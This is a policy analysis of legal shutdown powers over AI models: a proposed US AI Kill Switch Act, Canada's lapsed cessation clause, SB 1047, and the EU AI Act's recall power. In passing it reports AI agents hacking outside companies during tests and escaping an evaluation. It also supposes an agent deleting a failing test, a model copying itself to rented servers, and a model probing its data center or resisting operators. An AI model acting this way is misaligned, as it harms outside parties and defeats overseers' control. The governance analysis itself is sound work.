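Only the second kind requires any harm. The definition of the fourth does not require a risk either, although Reuters' report, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), summarizes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The definition includes examples, such as a system that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, but is not limited to them. If a company tells a coding agent to fix a bug and it instead deletes the test that detects the bug, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The trigger could therefore be nearly as easy to meet as the one for grounding aircraft.

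The trigger may come too late when people misuse a model. Suppose officials learned that a terrorist group was using a model to design a virus. The model would be doing what its user asked, and nobody would have died yet. The Secretary would have to argue that helping the group was a goal the developer did not intend, and a court might not agree. Perez criticizes the bill for covering completed incidents but not imminent harm.

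Officials might also learn of an incident late, because a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. California already requires disclosure to an authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will from January 2027, though neither state's law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

### From the order to the appeal

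The Secretary would act through CISA's director and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a presidential declaration of emergency. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident and may include any of the actions that companies must be able to perform. None of those actions concerns training, and Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not slow down how companies build their models. However, because the bill says "may include", a Secretary might be able to try other measures.

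A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. According to Perez, no other American proposal requires a company to preserve the weights and telemetry. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the failure and makes the halt reversible. It also means a dangerous model continues to exist, and the bill sets no security standard for the stored copy.

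The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to reply. On that timetable, Anthropic could have petitioned against the June 12 order by June 14 and received an answer by June 19, whereas the actual controls lasted until June 30. If the Secretary did not reply, the petition would automatically fail, so the company might never receive an explanation.

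The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives the court no deadline, but it keeps the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary, which are mostly unavailable under the export control statute.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would exceed the average daily revenue of any company that takes in less than $7.3 billion a year. It would be ruinous for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. For a lab with annual revenue of $70 billion, it would be about a tenth of daily revenue, and paying it might cost less than switching off the lab's main product.

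The department would also have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing any fine. In an emergency, a lawsuit by the Attorney General would be a stronger threat, because a company that defied a judge's order would risk contempt of court.

A clause near the end of the bill weakens the penalties further. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. A company that received a shutdown order, discovered that its shutdown mechanism did not work, and repaired it 29 days later could argue that it owed no penalty, even though the model had kept running in the meantime.

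### Testing, new models and internal use

The bill's exclusion for testing makes it doubtful that the July incident would be covered. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That reading is sensible, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test that went wrong.

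Models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests by early August, CNBC reported. Lieu cited unauthorized hacks of other companies as a reason to pass the bill quickly, yet the exclusion might cover all of these cases. Timing may partly explain this. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so its drafters were probably not thinking of tests that affect outside companies.

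Even a clearly applicable law would have done little to stop the July attack. For four days nobody knew whose agents were responsible, so the Secretary would not have known which company to order. By the time OpenAI traced the agents, Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. An order could still have required OpenAI to preserve its records and suspend the models involved.

The bill might also fail to cover new models, because it requires $500 million in revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, one that went on sale in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue, and the bill could not apply to it until January 2028. Its developer might have replaced it by then. On this reading, the bill would not have applied to Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when the government acted against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an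 AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also describes the revenue test as applying to the particular system.

A court could instead read "such technology" as covering all of a company's systems above the $100 million threshold. An established lab would then be covered from the day it released a new model, but a start-up selling its first model would still not be covered, however dangerous the model was.

The bill seems not to cover a model that only its developer uses, because it applies only if the company makes the technology available to a third party. One of the models involved in the July breach was unreleased. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated testing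 environments. If OpenAI had carried on as before, the bill would probably not have let the Secretary intervene.

CISA could narrow some of these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. For instance, it could count revenue from all of a company's models. Dropping the third-party condition would be riskier, since a company could argue that the power to update a definition doesn't include removing part of it. CISA could not update the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could fix the exclusion for testing.

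### What the bill leaves out

An order under the bill would have no expiry date, whereas an emergency order under the railroad statute can lapse if a review is unfinished after 30 days. Perez also notes that the bill sets no conditions for resuming service. A company could petition only in the first 48 hours, when it would probably still be working out what had happened. If it repaired the model three weeks later, it would have no formal way to ask the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but would have no duty to consider new evidence.

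Congress would have little control over an order. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident, the reasons for the order and the actions required, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. An order could continue without a vote, and the power to issue orders would be permanent. Information submitted by companies would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. There are good reasons to keep an AI system's weaknesses secret, but the exemption would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a shutdown was justified.

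The orders would also apply only to the company that operates the system. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies may control these. If a model had copied itself onto rented servers, that copy would keep running even if the developer shut down every official one. The Secretary would need other legal authority to make the cloud provider turn it off. Shutting down an agent also cannot undo a payment it has already made.

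### A duty to be able to stop

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to have the ability "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a training run, the finished model and every derivative they controlled. It would not have let the government use that capability. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

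SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, went further than the federal bill by covering training, but it left developers to decide whether to shut a model down in an emergency. If a model had started to resist its operators and the company had kept it running to avoid losing customers, no official could have used the bill to order an immediate halt.

Perez's study of recorded AI incidents suggests why both parts are necessary. Nothing interrupted the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents. In 632 of them, a stop was possible in principle but somebody lacked the means, and in 506 of these they lacked legal or institutional authority. For autonomous systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. These figures are only rough evidence about frontier models, because two language models did the initial coding, and of those 30 cases, half involved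 vehicles and only six involved software agents.

Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026 with an executive order that *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). They also had to recommend ways to place independent verification organizations inside AI labs, because of concern that California's existing law relies too much on developers' self-reporting. On September 23 the state named outside experts to help (*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, Governor of California, 2026). Such recommendations do not bind companies, so a mandatory shutoff would still need a statute.

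South Korea has nearly the opposite arrangement from SB 1047. Under a 2020 law, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Officials can act before an incident, whereas SB 1047 would have made them wait for one. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, and a company without one could plausibly claim good cause. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency because the law puts no agency in charge. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the function.

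China treats AI emergencies as part of its general system for managing disasters. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Guidelines issued that September sort generative AI incidents into four severity levels and describe how providers should prepare, monitor, respond and recover. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. Since July 2026, providers of AI services that imitate human interaction have had to limit functions or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and to store the relevant records.

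These powers are broader than anything in American law, but they originated in controls on information. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic risks is underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger stronger safeguards.

### Supporters, critics and the debate record

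Supporters present the American bill as a modest precaution. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no law ensures companies can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster, and expected developers with reliable controls to win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group concerned about human extinction, welcomed the bill but wanted more.

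Lieu's office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is stronger evidence of support for the duty on companies than of support for letting the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when to use the capability.

*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, raises the opposite worry, warning in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an overstatement, because the Secretary would have to find that an incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response and defend it in court. But orders have no end date, and the definition of loss of control is so loose that a Secretary who disliked a company could probably use some minor misbehavior by its model as the trigger. A tighter definition and a short expiry period would answer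 much of the objection without weakening the power in a real emergency.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that businesses could lose a model their operations rely on. The bill would require the developer to notify users of an order, but it does not guarantee them time to switch to another model. CISA would have to consider requiring a backup, but could decide not to.

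Foreign customers may be uneasy too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report from the day before the bill's introduction that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The bill would make that harder, though a foreign government might still prefer published rules to another private letter from the Commerce Department.

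Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, making its text public. The House referred it to the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, and in October Perez still listed Moran as the only cosponsor. The bill was still in committee in late November. The shutdown power has at least been discussed directly in public, as few powers hidden in larger packages are. The voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on September 29 recommends controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system.

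Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will join the leadership of the new Democratic majority. If he attached the bill to a year-end package, members would vote on the whole package at once, as they did when they extended the Defense Production Act. If the bill fails this year, he would have to reintroduce it, but the new House could then hold hearings on its exclusion for testing and its lack of rules for restarting a model.

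## Ministerial cessation orders in Canada's failed AI bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a single minister order a company to stop using or offering an AI system that seemed about to cause harm. Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, proposed four years after the Canadian act, the government could shut a model down only after an incident. The Canadian government tabled the legislation in June 2022 as the third part of a privacy bill called C-27, which died in January 2025.

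### The cessation clause

Section 17 of the Act would have let the minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to stop using it or making it available. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that using the system created "a serious risk of imminent harm".

Canadian courts treat "reasonable grounds to believe" as more than a suspicion but less than proof that something is probably true. This is somewhat stricter than American aviation law, which requires only an opinion. But the Canadian minister would have been judging what was about to happen, and would not have had to show that the system had already hurt anyone or misbehaved.

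A cessation order could have helped against a terrorist group using a model to design a virus, a case the American bill might not cover. The Canadian minister could have acted on intelligence about the group, provided that the model counted as high-impact. But the harm had to be "imminent", and the company could have argued that it was not if the group still needed six months in a laboratory.

The Act defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. In section 17, the word "serious" described the risk, not the harm, so a near-certain loss of modest sums by a few people arguably met the test. A small chance of catastrophe was a harder case because the company could argue that the risk was not serious.

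The bill gave the decision to one minister, by default the Minister of Industry. Unlike the Secretary of Homeland Security under the American bill, the minister did not have to consult anyone. The minister could also delegate the power to a senior official in the same department, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner.

### Audits, publication and the courts

Other clauses would have helped the minister find out about a danger. A company had to report as soon as feasible if the use of its high-impact system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The minister could demand the company's records. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the Act's rules, the minister could order an audit at the company's expense and then order the company to fix any problems the auditor found. The minister could issue a cessation order without any of these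 steps.

The minister could also have warned the public about a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, without notifying the company or getting its consent, if publication was essential to prevent the harm. But the warning could not have included confidential business information. A company might have claimed that the details of a newly discovered flaw were confidential, even though users would have needed them to protect themselves.

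The minister could file a certified copy of an order in the Federal Court, which made it enforceable as an order of that court. No judge had to examine the evidence first, and a company that kept its system running would have risked contempt of court. The contempt risk mattered because the Act's main offence covered breaches of sections 6 to 12, which did not include disobeying a cessation order. Prosecutors might have treated disobedience as obstruction, which carried a maximum fine of C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater.

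Executives who ignored an order would also have risked prosecution for a separate offence. It applied to anyone who made a system available while knowing that it was likely to seriously injure someone, or being reckless about that likelihood, if the injury then happened. An executive who had received a cessation order could hardly have claimed to be unaware of the risk. The maximum sentence was just under five years in prison.

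The AI part of Bill C-27 offered companies less protection than the privacy parts. The bill proposed a specialist tribunal to hear appeals from privacy rulings but gave it no authority over AI orders, so a developer would have had to ask the Federal Court for ordinary judicial review. Section 17 set no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it.

The clause would have let cessation orders take effect quickly. As reproduced in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), it exempted them from two sections of the Statutory Instruments Act, which require officials to examine a draft regulation and generally prevent it from taking effect before registration. It did not exempt them from that Act's publication rules, so a cessation order would presumably have appeared in the government's official gazette, unlike the US Commerce Department's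 letter to Anthropic.

### A model in training and a government system

A Toronto lab might find that a frontier model it is training has begun probing the data center's security. The original Act would have covered the lab, because a "person responsible" for a system included anyone who designed or developed it. If the model counted as high-impact, the minister could have demanded records and perhaps ordered an audit. But section 17 concerned danger from the "use" of a system and allowed the minister only to stop people from using it or making it available, which did not clearly cover a training run.

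The government could have argued that testing the model counted as using it. That argument would be stronger once training had ended and the lab's own engineers relied on the model to write code. The original clause might have reached a finished model that a company kept for internal use, which the American bill seems not to cover. The clause would have been less useful against a lab in California, where a Canadian minister has few means of enforcing an order beyond cutting off Canadian customers.

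The gap was clearer for government systems, because the Act did not apply to federal government institutions or to any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. If the military ran a model that began attacking civilian networks, the industry minister could not have ordered the military to stop using it. This would have been true even if the military had bought the model from a private company, as long as the military controlled its use.

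The exclusion would not have protected every company that sold AI to the state. If a vendor supplied a dangerous system to a local police force, the minister could have ordered the vendor to stop supplying it. It is less clear whether the order could also have stopped the police from running a copy on their own computers, because the Act's rules would have applied to AI in trade and commerce.

### Criticism of the bill

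The most basic objection was that the bill left too much undecided. It left cabinet to set the criteria for high-impact systems by regulation, and it did not define "serious harm." In *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), the law professor Teresa Scassa criticized how much of the Act depended on future regulations and how little the government had consulted the public before tabling it.

The minister could not have issued a cessation order until cabinet had defined a high-impact system. If a dangerous model had appeared before then, the government would have had to write the definition during the crisis. Members of Parliament were also being asked to approve a power to halt systems without knowing which systems it would cover.

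Critics also objected that the industry minister, whose department promotes Canadian AI companies, would have decided when to shut down their products. The law firm Blakes pointed out that the proposed AI commissioner would work inside the ministry with powers delegated by the minister, whereas Canada's Privacy Commissioner is independent and answers to Parliament. Yuka Sai, a consumer advocate, told the House of Commons industry committee that the bill's AI part "denies independent oversight" and lacked substance on high-impact systems and government use, according to openparliament.ca.

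A minister who wants the industry to grow may hesitate to halt a leading company's main product, even on good evidence. Giving the power to an independent regulator instead would reduce accountability, since an elected minister must answer to Parliament for a mistaken order. The law could combine independence with accountability by letting a regulator issue a short-term order and requiring a minister to approve any extension.

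### The government's reply

The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* defended the bill as "the first step towards a new regulatory system". Leaving the details to regulations would let cabinet update them as the technology changed. In late 2023, however, the government accepted that it had to put more of the detail in the Act itself. On November 28, Industry Minister François-Philippe Champagne sent the committee a full set of amendments and told members that the most consistent request had been for more clarity.

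His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), proposed to define high-impact systems by seven uses: employment, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. Cabinet could change the list after considering factors such as the severity of possible harm. None of the seven uses has much to do with hacking power grids or designing viruses. The important change for frontier models was a new category of "general-purpose" systems, which developers design for many purposes, including ones they have not foreseen.

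The amended cessation clause covered general-purpose systems as well as high-impact ones. It had no compute threshold or revenue test, so it would have applied to a model like Fable 5 from the day of its release. The amendment also changed the trigger from "a serious risk of imminent harm" to "a risk of imminent and serious harm". The new wording excluded trivial losses but no longer required the risk itself to be serious, which would have made it easier to stop a model with a small chance of killing many people.

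A second power would have let the minister halt a system even if it posed no imminent danger. If an audited company could not be brought into compliance with the Act, the minister could have ordered it to stop offering or operating the system. For example, a developer with no way to test whether its safeguards worked might have lost the right to sell its model in Canada.

The amendments also required companies to stop operating a system without being ordered to. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that its system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm were failing, had to investigate. If the suspicion proved correct, the operator had to report to the commissioner, stop operating the system until better safeguards were in place, and notify the commissioner when it resumed. The duty also covered near misses. The amendments had more rules on restarting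 a system than the AI Kill Switch Act has, though they let the operator decide, without anyone's approval, when its new safeguards were good enough.

The government made only some concessions on oversight. The commissioner would have taken over investigations, with power to enter premises, copy data and test models. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the commissioner would still have worked in the minister's department, and the minister would have kept the power to issue cessation orders. The government also kept its own systems outside the Act, arguing that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and an internal directive on automated decisions already bound them.

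The amendments weakened the bill for models in training. They limited the AI rules to systems and models that companies made available, or systems in use, in the course of trade. The department explained that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development. The minister would therefore have had less power over an unreleased model in a laboratory, where a halt is easiest to carry out, than over a chatbot on sale.

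### Thirty-one months in Parliament

The text of the cessation clause was public for 31 months. The House of Commons began its second-reading debate, on the principle of the bill, on November 4, 2022. Walsh reported that opposition parties supported the principle but wanted a thorough committee study. On April 24, 2023, the House approved the bill in two votes, listed in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. The Speaker had divided the question so that members could vote on the AI part separately from the privacy parts. The result is therefore better evidence of their views on AI than a vote on the whole package would have been, but members did not vote specifically on the power to halt a system.

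In a speech introducing the Act on March 7, 2023, a member outlining the AI part mentioned the minister's authority to order companies to produce records but not the authority to shut down their systems, according to openparliament.ca.

The bill then spent more than twenty months with the industry committee. Champagne testified on September 26, 2023, and two days later members asked to see the amendments he had described. On October 17 they requested the full text of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AI amendments until their hearings turned to AI. Champagne sent the AI amendments seventeen months after the government tabled the bill, leaving members just over thirteen months to consider a largely rewritten Act.

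The committee had not reported the bill back when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025 and Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ended the session and every government bill still before the House, so the cessation clause lapsed without a final vote. The power would have been permanent if the bill had passed. The bill required a parliamentary committee to review the new privacy law every five years but did not require a similar review of the AI Act.

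### Canadian policy since 2025

After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon held a 30-day consultation that September, in which more than 11,000 people took part, according to Baker McKenzie. This addressed the earlier complaint about consultation, but it led to a strategy rather than a new AI Act. Carney launched the strategy, *AI for All*, on June 4, 2026. The law firm Miller Thomson concluded that the government was not considering comprehensive legislation for now and was unlikely to revive the 2022 Act. McCarthy Tétrault, in *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), expects narrower rules aimed at particular risks.

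Two bills followed within days. Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies that run AI chatbots. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, Ridder (2026) reports that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada called it a good first step whose effect would depend on the details. Bill C-36, introduced on June 15, would replace the federal privacy law for businesses and require them to explain important automated decisions, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on AI risk management in Canada.

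Solomon has also proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission to oversee private-sector privacy and a new social media law. The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). Solomon spoke of fines in the billions, but a 3 percent fine would reach C$2 billion only for a company with annual revenue of at least C$67 billion. An independent commission could avoid the conflict of interest that troubled critics of the 2022 bill. But it would focus on privacy and online safety, and a model that can break into hospital networks may threaten people without violating the rules on either.

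The government has so far relied mainly on diplomacy to deal with frontier models. In September 2026, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). In November he was still voicing concern about the "frontier of AI" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). If a frontier model became dangerous tomorrow, ministers would have to ask its developer to stop or look for authority in laws written for other purposes, such as the Emergencies Act.

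## The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine the developer for refusing. The power comes from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 93 is in force, unlike Canada's cessation clause, whose bill never passed, and the American shutdown bill, which is still in committee. By early December the Commission had questioned developers about their security but had not announced a request to withdraw any model.

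### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. A company that puts such a model on the European market under its own name is a "provider" and must document how the model works. The provider has heavier duties if the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health or security.

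A model belongs in this class if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's reporting order. The training run of 6 × 10^25 operations described earlier would be six times over the line. Its 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second in practice, so they would cross the line after:

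10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 14.5 days

The run would still have more than ten weeks to go. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their use of computing power well before training starts, so the Commission should usually hear about a model before it is finished. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument.

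The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its size, test results and number of users. This partly solves the problem that better methods can make a fixed threshold obsolete. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the Council (where national governments vote) objects. The Act has no revenue test, so it can apply to a start-up's first model, which the American bill would not cover.

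Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From an alert to a request for withdrawal

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. A case can begin with a "qualified alert" to the AI Office from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should be in the systemic-risk class. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can open a case without one.

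The Commission can request documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office seek access to the weights, the source code and the servers hosting the model. The office can also make the provider switch off logging so it cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

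At several points, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before acting. The provider can use this dialogue to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission may make those commitments binding and close the matter, and it can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks them. Anthropic made similar promises while negotiating for the return of its models in June, but no statute governed that agreement.

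The last step is Article 93. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of all general-purpose providers
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

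The Commission must complete an evaluation before it can request a new safeguard, but the text does not require one before the Commission requests the model's withdrawal. A developer would object that a withdrawal should not be easier to obtain than a safeguard, and the principle of proportionality in EU law would support that objection. In an emergency, though, the wording would help the Commission, which might not have time for an evaluation.

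The first item also omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and security. If inspectors found that a lab was protecting its model weights poorly, the Commission could fine the lab, but it would need the second or third item to get the problem fixed under Article 93.

### What it means to recall a model

European product law has long distinguished withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which deals with products customers already have. The AI Act, reproduced with its recent amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adapts this distinction to software. Recalling an AI system can mean returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, the finished products people use, not for the models inside them. The Commission would have to apply the definitions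 to models by analogy.

Withdrawal and recall have nearly the same effect on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because closing the service blocks new customers and cuts off existing ones. Recall differs from withdrawal when customers hold copies of the model. If a developer had licensed its weights to ten banks that ran the model on their own machines, it would know whom to contact and could use its contracts to make them stop.

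Once the weights are public, the Commission faces a legal obstacle as well as the practical one of finding every copy. Article 93 applies only to providers, so it does not cover a website that hosts copies or a hospital that runs one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a published model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be more than 2 × 10^25 operations, far more than a hobbyist or an ordinary company could afford. The Commission would do better to intervene after the developer's notification but before the weights are released, if the Act allows it to act that early.

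### When a developer refuses

Article 93 measures are worded as requests, but the Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission can also fine a provider solely for refusing to answer an information request or for blocking an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

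Suppose a developer had worldwide revenue of €40 billion last year, a fifth of it from the EU, and ignored a request to withdraw its main model. The maximum fine would be:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The developer earns about €22 million a day in Europe, so the maximum fine equals 55 days of European sales. But the Act bases the fine on revenue from the preceding financial year. If the company's revenue has tripled since then, the same fine equals only 18 days of sales, and paying it may look cheaper than complying. A start-up with €50 million in revenue would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which is 30 percent of its revenue. These are ceilings, and the Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

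A fine is also slow, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The 2024 Act set no daily penalty for a provider of general-purpose models that keeps refusing to comply, whereas the American bill would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Commission has no power of its own to turn off a company's servers.

Companies have fairly strong rights to contest these decisions. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company promptly afterwards.

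The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company can also ask the General Court to annul a withdrawal measure, usually within two months, but the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The Commission might argue that a "request" is not yet a decision anyone can challenge, but that would be hard to argue when refusing the request can lead to a fine of €1.2 billion.

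### A danger that unfolds in hours

The ordinary sequence is too slow for an emergency, such as a model helping attackers shut down hospitals. Article 5(3) of the Commission's July 2026 implementing regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

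It requires a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears, on first inspection, to have broken the Act. That condition would matter if a developer had done everything the Act requires and someone still found a dangerous way around its safeguards. The Commission would probably argue that the safeguards must have been inadequate, but the developer could reply, as Anthropic did in June, that no model is impossible to trick.

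The legal basis for the interim power is also weak. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the AI Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Neither mentions an interim ban. A company could argue that the Commission used procedural rules to create a power that the legislators had not granted. It is also uncertain whether ignoring an interim order would be punishable, because the Act provides for fines when a company fails to comply with measures requested under Article 93, a different provision.

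The Commission may therefore be safer making an urgent Article 93 request and hearing the company afterwards. Either way, it must first learn of the danger. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which gives them up to two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Both routes cover only the European market. A developer could comply by blocking customers in Europe, which is easier than sorting customers by nationality, as the American order to Anthropic required. The model would keep running elsewhere, so a withdrawal would not stop criminals outside Europe from using it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

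### A model that its developer never releases

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those activities. The Act's preamble suggests that a developer's own model can count as being on the market if the developer uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. A lab that used an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot might therefore come under the Act, but a lab that only tested the model would not. Even for a covered model, withdrawal and recall do not obviously include stopping a training run.

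This exemption became a practical concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organizations' systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31. The Commission's formal powers began on August 2.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how labs prevented people or AI from stealing a model, and how they monitored its use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE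 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a first request risks a fine only after it receives another.

In September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

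In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to say an agent had been put into service because it escaped during a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

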